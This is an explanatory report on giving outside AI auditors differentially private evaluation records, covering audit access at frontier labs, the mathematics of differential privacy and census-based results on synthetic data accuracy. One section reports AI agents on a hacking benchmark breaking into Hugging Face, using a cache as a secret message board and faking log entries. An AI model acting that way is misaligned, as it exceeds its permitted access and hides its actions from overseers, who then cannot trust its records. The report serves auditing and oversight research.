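# Differentially private evaluation records for outside AI auditors, and what they cost in accuracy

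## What would a lab share with an outside auditor, and what does differential privacy promise?

Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models test them for dangerous or unwanted behaviour and publish the results mostly as rates, such as the share of harmful requests that a model answered. They calculate these rates from evaluation records. Each record is one row of results, for example one test conversation with its category, the model's output and a pass or fail label. Outside auditors, who check a company's safety claims without working for it, want to see these records. Companies hesitate to share them because the records may contain private conversations, trade secrets or instructions that a criminal could use.

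Differential privacy (DP) is a possible compromise. It is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a published output can reveal about any one record, and organisations meet it by adding random noise. A lab could use it to release noisy totals and counts, or a file of artificial records that resembles the real one. Both make the auditor's figures less accurate, though not always by the same amount.

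### Who audits frontier AI, and what they see

Six American companies have promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026. The promise comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, but reports from December list SpaceX instead of xAI.

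The accord set no dates, but officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. All of this remains voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the auditor's purpose as "to monitor model safety" and does not specify what data the auditor would get.

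Companies differ in how much access they give outside evaluators, and Anthropic has so far given the most. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. The METR team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information such evaluators should see.

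An auditor may see evidence that it isn't free to publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. A company can therefore withhold data from the auditor or only from everyone else, and a differentially private release might in principle help in either case.

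OpenAI described its own terms a year earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It has given assessors early versions of models, selected evaluation results, models with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's written reasoning. For a review of its methods for the open-weight model gpt-oss, it also shared evaluation rollouts, the full runs that a model produces during a test. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Under the sample contract, the outputs of an unreleased model are OpenAI's confidential information even when the assessor ran the test, so an auditor who generates evaluation records before a launch cannot pass them on without written approval.

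In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Level 2, their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. They judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible; at level 4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Access is only one factor in an audit's level, but the lower the level, the more the auditor takes the company's figures on trust. They write that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products.

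### The Hugging Face investigation

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives a recent example of how narrow an auditor's authority can be. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the paper, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

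METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms each of these points and adds context that makes them less discouraging. Two of the investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The investigation was planned for two days, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not query the main model either, because the company had blocked access to it after the incident. METR writes that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those noted in the text, though it limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets.

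The team did get records in bulk. OpenAI handed over about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the raw reasoning, and attested that they were unredacted. It also supplied 1.2 million entries from a cache that the agents had turned into a secret message board. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were also in the earlier set. METR significantly expanded and revised its report over the return visits.

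The investigators could then check how complete their dataset was. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also found that over 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, where an agent had made the log show a different command from the one that ran. All the successful fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but someone with only a table of totals could not have noticed them.

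### What an auditor does with records

A summary rate is weak evidence. Suppose a lab runs a model through 10,000 test conversations, counts 120 failures and reports a failure rate of 1.2%.

An auditor who has the rows can recompute the figure. This is useful because the figure depends on choices that a summary doesn't show, such as whether the lab dropped conversations that crashed halfway or counted a retry as a fresh attempt.

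The auditor can also check the labels, which are often assigned by another AI model that makes mistakes. Suppose the auditor rereads 200 of the 9,880 passes and finds two that should have been failures. If the same 1% of all the passes were wrong, the file would contain about 99 missed failures, and the true failure rate would be near 2.2%. With only two cases to go on, the real number could be well above or below that, but the auditor could not make the estimate without the conversations.

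Failure rates can also differ between subgroups. If 300 of the conversations concern self-harm and 45 of the 120 failures are among them, the model fails 15% of the time on that topic and under 0.8% elsewhere. A lab that chooses which breakdowns to publish may never publish that one. Goyal and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that plain data is useful to auditors. In simulated audits, they varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make and how much computing capacity the auditor's tool had. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to the internals for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, but access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in the response to a different input. The data came from fresh queries, so the finding applies only loosely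 to shared records.

### The guarantee

DP concerns the procedure that produces an output, and no one can tell by looking at a single published table whether it is private. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the basic definition in 2006. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and publishes something, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that are identical except that one contains a single extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair, in either order, and for every set S of possible outputs,

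Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Whatever the auditor receives would have been nearly as likely if any given conversation had been missing from the file. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the two probabilities can differ: by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5. If someone thinks it 50% likely that a particular conversation is in the file, then with δ at zero, the release can raise that estimate to at most 73% when ε is 1, and to at most 99.3% when ε is 5. These bounds hold even if that person already knows every other record.

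Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, independently of the others, would satisfy the definition. With 10,000 records and δ = 1/10,000, it would expose one whole conversation on average. Practitioners therefore set δ to zero or far below 1 divided by the number of records.

The simplest way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism. Adding or removing one conversation changes the failure count of 120 by at most 1, and this maximum change is the count's sensitivity. The lab adds to the count a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero and has density at x proportional to e^(−|x|/b). The scale b equals the sensitivity divided by ε, so here b = 1/ε.

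The proof compares the probability density of the lab publishing some value y when the true count is 120 and when it is 121. The distances from y to the two counts differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which is e^ε.

The noise stays within about 3/ε of zero 95% of the time. At ε = 1, the auditor would usually see a number between 117 and 123, which implies a failure rate between 1.17% and 1.23% if the total of 10,000 is public. At ε = 0.1, the range widens to 90–150, or 0.9% to 1.5%. The noise does not grow with the size of the file, so it has little effect on large totals, but it can exceed a small cell count (the number of records in one narrow category). If a category holds one failure, then at ε = 1 the published figure falls below zero about 18% of the time.

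Sensitivity depends on the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one record. If the lab wants to protect users instead of conversations, and one user may have contributed up to 20 conversations, the sensitivity rises to 20 and the range at ε = 1 becomes ±60. Some quantities have no natural limit. One transcript in the Hugging Face investigation could run to many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so a lab that wanted to publish total transcript length would first have to cap the length each transcript can add to the total.

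Two further properties determine what an auditor can do with such releases. The first is post-processing, which means that no computation on an already private output can weaken the guarantee. The auditor may round the numbers, divide them or compare them with outside data, because the inequality covers every set of outputs and therefore anything derived from them.

The other is composition, the rule that the epsilons of several releases from one dataset add up, as do their deltas. The privacy budget is the total the lab will allow. A table of failures in 12 non-overlapping categories uses ε only once, since each conversation falls in one category. If the lab also publishes the overall total, it has to split the budget between the table and the total. If the budget is ε = 1 and each gets half, every figure has noise of about ±6, and the 12 noisy categories will generally not add up to the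 noisy total. Separate releases like these, which may not be consistent with each other, are called noisy answers.

Overlapping questions use up the privacy budget quickly. An auditor who wanted 50 different breakdowns from a total ε of 1 would get 0.02 for each, and a range of ±150 around counts that sum to 120. A tighter composition rule helps when there are many small releases. A thousand releases at ε = 0.01 add up to 10 under the simple rule, but to about 1.8 under the tighter one if the lab accepts a δ of one in a million. Auditors still have to ration their questions, and they seldom know them all at the start. The Hugging Face team, for example, needed three visits.

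### Three meanings of "record-level output"

Releasing a file of records avoids the rationing. The lab would use privacy budget once, to create the file, and the auditor could then count anything in it with no further privacy loss, because post-processing doesn't weaken the guarantee. But people use "record-level" to mean three different things.

OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators real records. Such records support every check described above, but they have no differential privacy, even with names deleted, because removing a conversation from the file visibly removes it from the output.

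A lab could instead add noise to the real records one by one. The standard method for a pass or fail label is randomised response, which keeps each label with a fixed probability and flips it otherwise. At ε = 1, the lab keeps the true label 73% of the time. The invented file, which has 120 real failures, would then show roughly 2,745, nearly all of them flipped passes. The auditor knows the flipping rate and can correct the total for it, but can't correct any single row. The method hides a row's label but not the row's existence. It also gives little protection if the lab shares the conversation along with the label, because an auditor who can read the text can label it again and undo the noise.

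To make synthetic records, the lab adds DP noise to measurements of the real file, such as counts of each combination of category and label, and then generates artificial rows that match the noisy measurements. Because the result is microdata (individual records), every count is zero or more and all the counts add up. A known theorem shows that this consistency can make the results less accurate than separate noisy answers. Synthetic records let an auditor estimate rates and examine subgroups that the lab didn't think to report on. The auditor can't use them to check labels, because synthetic rows don't correspond to real conversations.

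As of December 2026, no lab appears to have given an outside auditor evaluation records of either private kind. The arrangements that OpenAI, Anthropic and METR describe rely on contracts, on-site work and redaction. Nobody has published a measurement of the accuracy loss on real audit data, so any estimate has to come from theorems and results in other settings.

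## Why are synthetic records less accurate than separate noisy answers?

If the lab sorts the 120 failures in the invented test file of 10,000 conversations into 1,000 narrow categories, most categories will hold no failures. An auditor wants the number of failures in each category and the total. If the lab adds noise to each of these 1,001 figures separately, they all have the same typical error. If it releases synthetic records instead, it can keep either the total or the category counts that accurate, but for some files it can't do both.

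Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2021) proved this in *An Uncertainty Principle is a Price of Privacy-Preserving Microdata*. Most of them worked at the US Census Bureau, which had already run into the problem. In early test releases of its private census data, some counts taken from the finished records had much larger errors than the noisy measurements used to build those records.

### The trade-off

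Suppose the table has d cells and each failure is counted in exactly one of them. To give separate noisy answers, the lab again splits the privacy budget equally between the table and the total, so it adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to every cell and to the total. The expected square of Laplace noise is twice the square of its scale, so each figure has an expected squared error of 8/ε². At ε = 1, the typical (root-mean-square) error in each figure is about 2.8 failures, however many cells the table has.

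Now suppose the lab publishes records, and the auditor gets every figure by counting rows. Write C² for the expected squared error that the method guarantees for every cell, and D² for the one it guarantees for the total. Both guarantees have to hold for every possible input file. Abowd and colleagues prove that with δ = 0 the lab faces a choice:

- If D² stays within a constant multiple of 1/ε², as it does with separate noise, then C² must be at least a constant times log²(d)/ε².
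- If C² stays within a constant multiple of 1/ε², then D² must be at least a constant times d²/ε².

(The paper's formal theorem mistakenly omits the squares on C and D in the second case, but the introduction has the correct version.) The same proof also rules out a compromise that keeps both errors only slightly above 1/ε².

### Two ways to build the records

Abowd and colleagues also give two methods that come within a constant factor of these limits, one for each side of the choice.

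The first method keeps the cells accurate. The lab adds geometric noise, the whole-number version of Laplace noise, to each cell count, drawing the value k with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). The lab doesn't measure the total, so the cells get the whole privacy budget. It then replaces negative counts with zero and writes as many rows for each cell as its resulting count.

Clipping at zero can't make a cell less accurate, because the true count is never negative and raising a negative figure to zero brings it closer to that count. The squared error of each cell is at most 2/ε², which is lower than that of the separate answers.

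The total comes out too high because clipping negative counts to zero removes only negative errors. Suppose all 120 failures are in one category and the other 999 are empty. At ε = 1, each empty category gets 0.43 invented failures on average. This adds about 425 failures across the table, so an auditor who counts the rows finds roughly 545 instead of 120. If the lab had kept the negative counts, most of the noise would have cancelled and the sum would typically have been off by about 43. The sum's squared error grows in proportion to d, the number of categories, when the errors are independent and average zero, but in proportion to d² when they are all biased in the same direction.

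The second method keeps the total accurate:

1. The lab adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to every cell and to the total, exactly as it would for separate answers. If the noisy total is negative, the lab sets it to zero.
2. It looks for non-negative cell values that add up to the noisy total and lie as close as possible to the noisy cells, measured by the sum of squared differences.
3. It writes one row per category and gives the row that value as a weight.

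To solve step 2, the lab subtracts the same amount γ from every noisy cell and sets anything below zero to zero, choosing γ so that the results add up correctly. The total's squared error is at most 8/ε², as with separate noise. But when most cells are empty, γ has to be large enough to remove nearly all of their positive noise, and the lab also subtracts it from the counts in nonempty cells.

Suppose a file has only seven failures, all in one category out of 1,000, and ε is again 1. About 15 of the empty categories will have noisy counts above 7, so the real one can't be identified from its count. To bring the sum down to about seven, γ has to be near 10. The real category then falls to zero roughly nine times in ten, and the seven failures appear in three or four categories that had none. The expected squared error of the real category's count is above 40, compared with 8 for a separate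 noisy answer.

### Why no other method does better

A short argument shows that the inaccuracy isn't due to a flaw in these two methods. It uses one file with no failures and d other files that each have m failures, all in a single category that is different for each file. The lab's method has to work on all of these files.

1. On the file whose failures are in category i, the cell's typical error is at most C. The synthetic records must therefore show at least m − C failures in that category on average.
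2. That file differs from the empty one by m records. Applying the privacy guarantee m times shows that the probability of any output differs between the two files by a factor of at most e^(εm). Counts of rows are never negative, so the same factor limits how much their average can differ. On the empty file, then, the records must still show at least (m − C)·e^(−εm) failures in category i on average.
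3. The same holds for each of the d categories. On the empty file, the synthetic total must average at least d·(m − C)·e^(−εm). The true total is zero, so all of this is error, and D must be at least as large.

The bound is tightest at m = C + 1/ε, where it becomes

D ≥ (d/ε) · e^(−(1 + εC)).

If C is a fixed multiple of 1/ε, D has to grow in proportion to d, and if D is a fixed multiple of 1/ε, C has to grow like log(d)/ε. Squaring these errors gives the two halves of the theorem. The formula also covers the cases in between, where each extra 1/ε of error that the lab accepts in the cells lowers the minimum error of the total by a factor of about 2.7.

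Step 2 does not apply to separate noisy answers, because their errors can be negative. On the empty file, the noise in each cell averages to zero, so nothing accumulates across the table.

This is called a packing argument because it packs many distinguishable files within a small distance of one file, and the method has to set aside some probability for each. The proof by Abowd and colleagues follows the same plan but bounds probabilities instead of averages. It also keeps the total the same in every file by moving a few records from one large cell into another, so the difficulty doesn't depend on starting from an empty file. The constants in that version are loose. Even with its free parameter at the most favourable value, the published inequality rules out matching the accuracy of separate answers only when a table has more than about 31 million cells, while the averaging argument rules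 it out beyond about 130. With 1,000 cells and ε = 1, the averaging argument shows that a method with a total as accurate as separate noise must allow a squared error of about 24 in some cell, three times what separate noise gives.

### Hard files, easy files and the cause of the loss

This loss of accuracy is a worst case and doesn't occur for many files. Abowd and colleagues describe a hard file as one with log(d)/ε records in a single cell and none anywhere else. For 1,000 cells at ε = 1, log(d)/ε is 6.9, which is why the example above used seven failures. Seven is about as large as the noise that appears by chance somewhere among a thousand empty cells. A count of 120 would be well above that noise, and a method designed to look for such gaps could keep it nearly intact.

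An easy file has large counts in every cell. If each of the 1,000 categories held 50 failures, noise of scale 2 would almost never push a count below zero. The second method would then only shift every cell by the same small amount to make the sum match the noisy total. The squared error per cell would be (8/ε²)·(1 − 1/d + 1/d²), slightly less than for separate answers, because the noisy total gives some information about the cells.

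Synthetic records lose accuracy because their figures must both add up and be non-negative, in a table with many small or empty cells. Either requirement can be met alone without losing accuracy. The easy file does this for figures that add up, and clipping does it for non-negative cells, as long as nobody adds them up. Rounding to whole records isn't the cause, because the theorem also applies to files whose rows carry fractional weights. A file with negative weights would avoid the loss, but nobody could read its rows as individual conversations.

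Rassouli and Varasteh (2026), in *Differentially Private Consistent Release of Counting Queries*, study the range requirement on its own. In their setting, the lab must publish a single count as one of M possible values. With δ = 0, the lowest achievable probability of publishing a wrong value, for the worst-case true count, rises with M towards 2/(1 + e^ε).

Geometric noise with no limits on its range leaves a count unchanged with probability (1 − e^(−ε))/(1 + e^(−ε)), so the count is wrong with probability 2/(1 + e^ε), exactly the limit Rassouli and Varasteh found. At ε = 1 this is 53.8%. A count that must lie between 0 and 10 can have a very slightly lower error probability, 53.6%, so keeping one count in range does not reduce accuracy on this measure.

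However, the measure ignores the size of an error. One of the optimal methods treats the range as a circle, so when the true count is 0, it publishes 10 as often as 1, which would matter a good deal to an auditor. For squared error, the clipping argument is better evidence, and it leads to the same conclusion about a single count.

### Weaker privacy guarantees

Abowd and colleagues prove versions of the theorem for two weaker forms of differential privacy, (ε, δ)-differential privacy with δ above zero and concentrated differential privacy. The concentrated form limits a type of average privacy loss through a parameter ρ and suits Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Any method that satisfies ε-differential privacy also satisfies the concentrated form with ρ = ε²/2. The table gives expected squared errors, and the last two columns leave out constant factors.

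| Guarantee | Separate answers, every figure | Records with an accurate total: worst cell | Records with accurate cells: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε only (δ = 0) | 8/ε² | log²(d)/ε² | d²/ε² |
| Concentrated | 1/ρ | log(d)/ρ | nearly d²/ρ |
| ε and δ | 8/ε² | the smaller of log²(d)/ε² and log²(ε/δ)/ε² | d²/ε² |

The cell penalty is smaller under the concentrated form because very large values are much rarer in Gaussian noise. The largest of d Gaussian values grows only like the square root of log(d), so the lab can subtract less to remove the false counts. "Nearly d²" means the proven minimum grows at least as fast as d raised to any power below 2, while the clipping method reaches d².

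Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the cell penalty stops growing at about log²(ε/δ). A lab can reach this ceiling by limiting the noise to about (2/ε)·log(4/δ) and letting δ cover the small chance that the cut-off reveals something. The ceiling helps only if the number of cells, d, is larger than roughly ε/δ. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the table would need over a million cells. The penalty on the total has no such ceiling for any sensible choice of δ.

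### An earlier result on sparse tables

The half of the theorem that concerns cells goes back to *Differential Privacy on Finite Computers* (Balcer and Vadhan, 2017), which studies tables with too many possible cells for any computer to write out, such as one with a cell for every possible web address. A practical method has to publish a short list of non-empty cells and let readers assume that the rest are zero. Balcer and Vadhan proved that if the list never has more than n′ entries and the table has at least n′² possible cells, no such method can guarantee an error for each cell smaller than a constant times the smaller of log(d)/ε and log(1/δ)/ε.

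Their proof is also a packing argument, but it ends differently. Because the file might have a moderate count in any one of d cells, the method must give each of those cells some chance of appearing on the list. The expected number that appear can't exceed n′, so the error must be large for a large table. They point out that such a list is a synthetic dataset, since its counts are non-negative and anyone can expand it into rows.

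Balcer and Vadhan treated the total number of records as public, so they didn't have to consider its accuracy. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that their results for the ε and (ε, δ) guarantees follow from Balcer and Vadhan's earlier bound. Abowd and colleagues added the trade-off with the accuracy of the total, and a version for concentrated differential privacy, which needed a separate information-theoretic proof.

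Balcer and Vadhan also showed how to avoid their own bound. The lab can publish a compact formula, instead of a list, that returns a noisy count for any cell the reader asks about. The formula generates the noise for empty cells when someone looks them up, so it describes a table full of small non-zero counts without storing them. Each answer's typical error is proportional to 1/ε, which matches separate noise up to a constant factor. But the counts can't go below zero, so adding up all the cells would give a total that is far too high, as happens with clipping.

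The time needed to look up one cell in that formula grows with the number of records. *Differentially Private Sparse Vectors with Low Error, Optimal Space, and Fast Access* (Aumüller, Lebeda and Pagh, 2021) describes a version in which the time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of cells. Its error is still proportional to 1/ε, and it takes up about as much space as a plain list of the non-empty cells. With either design, an auditor would receive a lookup tool instead of a file of rows.

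### Average error and largest error

The size of the loss depends on the error measure. Abowd and colleagues average each figure's squared error over the random noise, then take the largest of these averages. Most theoretical work on differential privacy instead takes the largest error among all the figures in each release, then averages it over releases.

The two error measures can rank the same pair of releases in opposite orders. In the file with seven failures in one of 1,000 categories, at ε = 1, separate noisy answers typically put each category's count off by 2.8. The worst of the 1,000 counts is off by about 15 on average, but it falls in a different category each time the lab draws fresh noise. With records fitted to the noisy total, the worst count is usually off by only about 7, but it is nearly always the count for the one category that has any failures. The error in that category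 is therefore usually about 7 with the records, compared with a typical 2.8 with separate answers.

Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues (2026) show in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (Theorem 7) that if some private method answers any given set of counting questions with an expected largest error of α, then a private method for producing synthetic records has an expected largest error of at most a constant times α on the same questions. They measure errors as fractions of the file.

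In the proof, the lab first obtains the noisy answers. It then searches all possible sets of non-negative row weights for the one that makes the largest gap between its answers and the noisy ones as small as possible. The real file is one of the candidates, and its largest gap is the largest error in the noisy answers, so the gap for the chosen weights can't be bigger than that error. Since the noisy answers are themselves within that error of the truth, the answers from the chosen weights are off by at most twice as much. Finally, the lab draws rows at random according to the weights, using enough rows that sampling adds only another constant multiple of α to the error.

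This is compatible with the result of Abowd and colleagues because the largest error from separate noise already grows with log(d). The records are less accurate by a factor of log(d) only on a measure where the error from separate noise doesn't include that factor.

Balcer and Vadhan defend the figure-by-figure measure because many analysts care about only one or a few cells, and because people read error bars one figure at a time. Abowd and colleagues add that the largest error can't distinguish a figure that is consistently wrong from one that was wrong once by chance. The figure-by-figure measure suits an auditor who asks about one category named in advance, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and the theorem should concern that auditor. An auditor who scans the whole table for the category with the most failures is exposed to the largest error and gains little from separate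 answers.

### When the auditor has very many questions

Non-overlapping cells and their total use the privacy budget only twice, however large d is. When questions overlap, each uses its own share of the budget, and with enough overlapping questions, synthetic records can be more accurate than separate answers.

Ghazi and colleagues set out the best error rates known for the largest error. Let n be the number of records, q the number of questions and N the number of different rows that could exist. For δ = 0, the best known upper limit on the error, as a fraction of the file and without constant factors, is the smallest of these:

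- q/(nε), which is best when there are few questions
- √(N·log q)/(nε), which is best when there are few possible rows
- (log N · log q/(nε))^(1/3), which is best when the file is small compared with the numbers of questions and possible rows

Nobody has yet proved that these are optimal for δ = 0. For δ > 0, the optimal rates are known up to constant factors and follow a similar pattern.

The third rate, which depends only on the logarithm of the number of questions, comes from private multiplicative weights, a method Hardt and Rothblum introduced in 2010. The lab starts with synthetic data in which every possible row has equal weight. In each round, it privately picks a question that the synthetic data answers especially badly, measures the error with added noise, and shifts weight towards rows that would reduce it. It stops when no question has a large error. Each round uses some of the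 privacy budget, but the number of rounds needed depends on log N and the target accuracy, not on the number of questions. Questions that the synthetic data already answers well use almost none of this budget.

For a rough comparison, suppose each of the 10,000 conversations has 20 yes-or-no attributes, which allows about a million different rows, and ε is 1. With 10,000 overlapping questions, the first rate gives an error as large as the whole file, which would make separate answers useless, while the third rate gives an error of about 23%. With a million questions, the error in separate answers would be a hundred times larger, but the error at the third rate would rise only to about 27%.

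These figures leave out constant factors. In general, the computing time grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With an error of 23 percentage points, an auditor could not detect a failure rate of 1.2%. To reduce the error given by the third rate to one percentage point with 10,000 questions, the lab would need about 130 million conversations.

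## How large has the loss been, and which releases avoid it?

Measured losses have been moderate and partly avoidable. Abowd and colleagues tested several ways of building synthetic records on census data, and the commonly used one multiplied the squared error of the total by 2.8 to 5.4. Another method removed nearly all of that loss but made the worst cell less accurate in most tables.

### The census experiments

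The study used 15 tables from the 2016 American Community Survey, each for an area whose racial make-up was unusual for its state. Each table has 216 cells, one for every combination of 9 race groups and 24 Hispanic-origin groups. The study also used an artificial table of 100 cells, with 10,000 people in one cell and nobody in the others.

For each census table, they added noise to 250 figures, with a total ε of 0.5: the table total, the 9 race counts, the 24 origin counts and the 216 cells. Each person contributes to four of these figures, so the Laplace noise has scale 8 and a standard deviation of about 11 people. They then fitted a set of cell values to the noisy figures, repeated the process 1,000 times per table, and averaged the squared errors.

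For comparison, they also ran a fit that allows negative cells. Its figures add up, but nobody could turn them into records. Ordinary non-negative fitting minimises the same sum of squared gaps but keeps every cell at zero or above. The table gives the range of squared errors across the 15 census tables.

| Fitting method | Total | All cells, summed | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative cells allowed | 107 | 23,906 | 143 |
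| Ordinary non-negative | 300–584 | 562–2,884 | 95–136 |
| Sequential | 86–146 | 430–2,484 | 93–311 |
| Reweighted | 107–113 | 410–2,870 | 79–259 |

A squared error of 107 in the total means it is typically off by about 10 people, and ordinary fitting raises this to between 17 and 24. Results were similar for the artificial table, where the squared error was 101 when negative cells were allowed, 462 with ordinary fitting and 109 with reweighted fitting.

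In the cells, by contrast, banning negative counts reduced the summed error by 88% to 98%. Most of these cells are empty or nearly empty, so knowing that a count can't be negative is informative, especially in combination with a noisy subtotal.

Suppose nine cells are all empty, their noisy counts are 12, 8, 5, 3, −2, −4, −6, −9 and −11, and their noisy subtotal is 4. If negative values are allowed, the best fit adds 0.8 to every cell. The squared errors of the cells sum to about 500, but the fitted subtotal is 3.2, close to the true value of zero, because large positive and negative errors cancel. If negative values are banned, nothing can cancel the 12 and the 8, so the fit shrinks them to bring the subtotal nearer to 4. The fitted cells are 6.7, 2.7 and seven zeros. Their squared errors sum to only 52, but the fitted subtotal is 9.3, further from zero than when negative values were allowed.

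These small upward errors add up in the table's total. Ordinary fitting can't prevent this because it gives the noisy total no more weight than any single cell.

### Reweighted and sequential fitting

Reweighted fitting tries to identify the cells that contain only noise and reduce their influence. It works through each set of non-overlapping figures, such as the 216 cells:

1. It looks for a cutoff that noise alone would rarely reach. If all 216 cells were empty, the largest noisy count would exceed about 74 only 1% of the time.
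2. It keeps the full weight of any count above the cutoff, since that cell probably does have people in it.
3. It divides the weight of each count below the cutoff by a large number, more than 3,000 in this example.
4. It adds up the low counts, including the negative ones, and treats their sum as one extra measurement. Positive and negative noise largely cancel in this sum, so it is a reasonable estimate of how many people the low cells contain together.
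5. It runs ordinary non-negative fitting on the revised list of measurements.

The procedure uses only the noisy figures, so it is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. Abowd and colleagues have no proof that it performs well on every table, and their theorem guarantees that some tables will still cause problems. Reweighted fitting produced a larger worst-cell error than ordinary fitting in 13 of the 15 census tables.

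In sequential fitting, the user instead ranks groups of statistics by importance. The method fits the most important group first, then each later group in turn, holding the earlier results fixed. Abowd and colleagues ranked the total first, then the race and origin counts, then the cells. Holding results fixed made the calculation hard for their software, which often failed. They kept only the successful runs, so the errors in the table are slightly too low.

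*How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey by Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), reports that methods that measure noisy counts and then fit data to them still dominate private synthesis of tabular data, so the choice of fitting method still matters. Mullins, Fuentes and colleagues (2024) developed a faster fitting step for data with many attributes in *Efficient and Private Marginal Reconstruction with Local Non-Negativity*. It makes the published tables consistent and non-negative, which they found often reduces error, but it outputs tables, not records.

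### What happened in the 2020 Census

The US Census Bureau added noise to a large set of counts for its 2020 tables, then fitted records to the noisy counts so that the tables would contain consistent, non-negative whole numbers. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023) evaluated this system in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, using test releases that the Bureau had made from 2010 data. They knew each block's population count from the 2010 census because the Bureau's older privacy method swapped similar households between blocks without changing any block's population.

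Block populations in the noisy file were wrong by 39.1 people on average, and fitting reduced this error to 4.9. The median populated block has 23 people, so the noisy figures were of little use for a single block. For comparison, the Bureau estimates that missed and wrongly included people cause an average error of about 5.5 per block. Fitting made little difference to census tracts, which typically have about 4,000 people and had their own measurements.

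The fitted errors were smaller but less random. The system tended to overcount small blocks and undercount large ones by two or three people. Kenny and colleagues also compared two independent runs and found that the errors partly repeated, with a correlation of 0.45 across blocks and 0.62 across block groups. The correlation for tracts was about zero, as expected from pure noise.

The highest correlation, 0.63, was for the voting-age population of towns and cities. When two runs share a fixed bias and have independent noise, the correlation equals the systematic share of the error variance. So 63% is a better estimate of that share than the roughly 40% that Kenny and colleagues get by squaring the correlation. An auditor can't remove systematic error by averaging repeated releases.

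These biases were larger in early test versions. The Bureau reduced them over several rounds of user feedback, during which it also changed the algorithm and the privacy budget.

Abowd (2023) recalls in *Noisy Measurements Are Important* that 62 prominent researchers asked for the noisy file itself in August 2021. The Bureau published its first such file in April 2023, but it had already deleted the one behind an earlier test release. A lab that may want to release its noisy answers later has to save them when it makes the records.

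### Publishing the noisy answers too

If a lab builds synthetic records only from noisy answers, it can publish both the records and the answers with no additional privacy loss. Abowd and colleagues recommend this method for any organisation releasing private microdata. The auditor could explore the synthetic records and take important totals from the noisy answers.

In one example, clipping at ε = 1 turns 120 failures into about 545. An auditor who also has the noisy cells can add them up, including the negative ones, and will typically get within about 43 of the true total. If the lab has used half the privacy budget for the total, the noisy total will typically be within 3 of the true one.

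The noisy answers are less convenient for new groupings, because combining 100 noisy cells into one topic makes the typical error ten times that of a single cell. Kenny and colleagues saw this in the census file, where counts of Hispanic and multiracial people were especially noisy because each combined many separate measurements. They concluded that analysts should not treat the raw counts as exact, although analysts can use them well in statistical models that account for the noise.

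A lab that publishes two answers to the same question should say beforehand which one is official. Otherwise it could quote whichever failure rate looks better.

### Negative weights and priorities

A lab could put the noisy answers into a single file by giving each row a weight and allowing some weights to be negative. The auditor would add up weights instead of counting rows. This avoids the trade-off between cells and totals. On the census tables, it would give an accurate total but a summed cell error of nearly 24,000, as shown in the first line of the table above.

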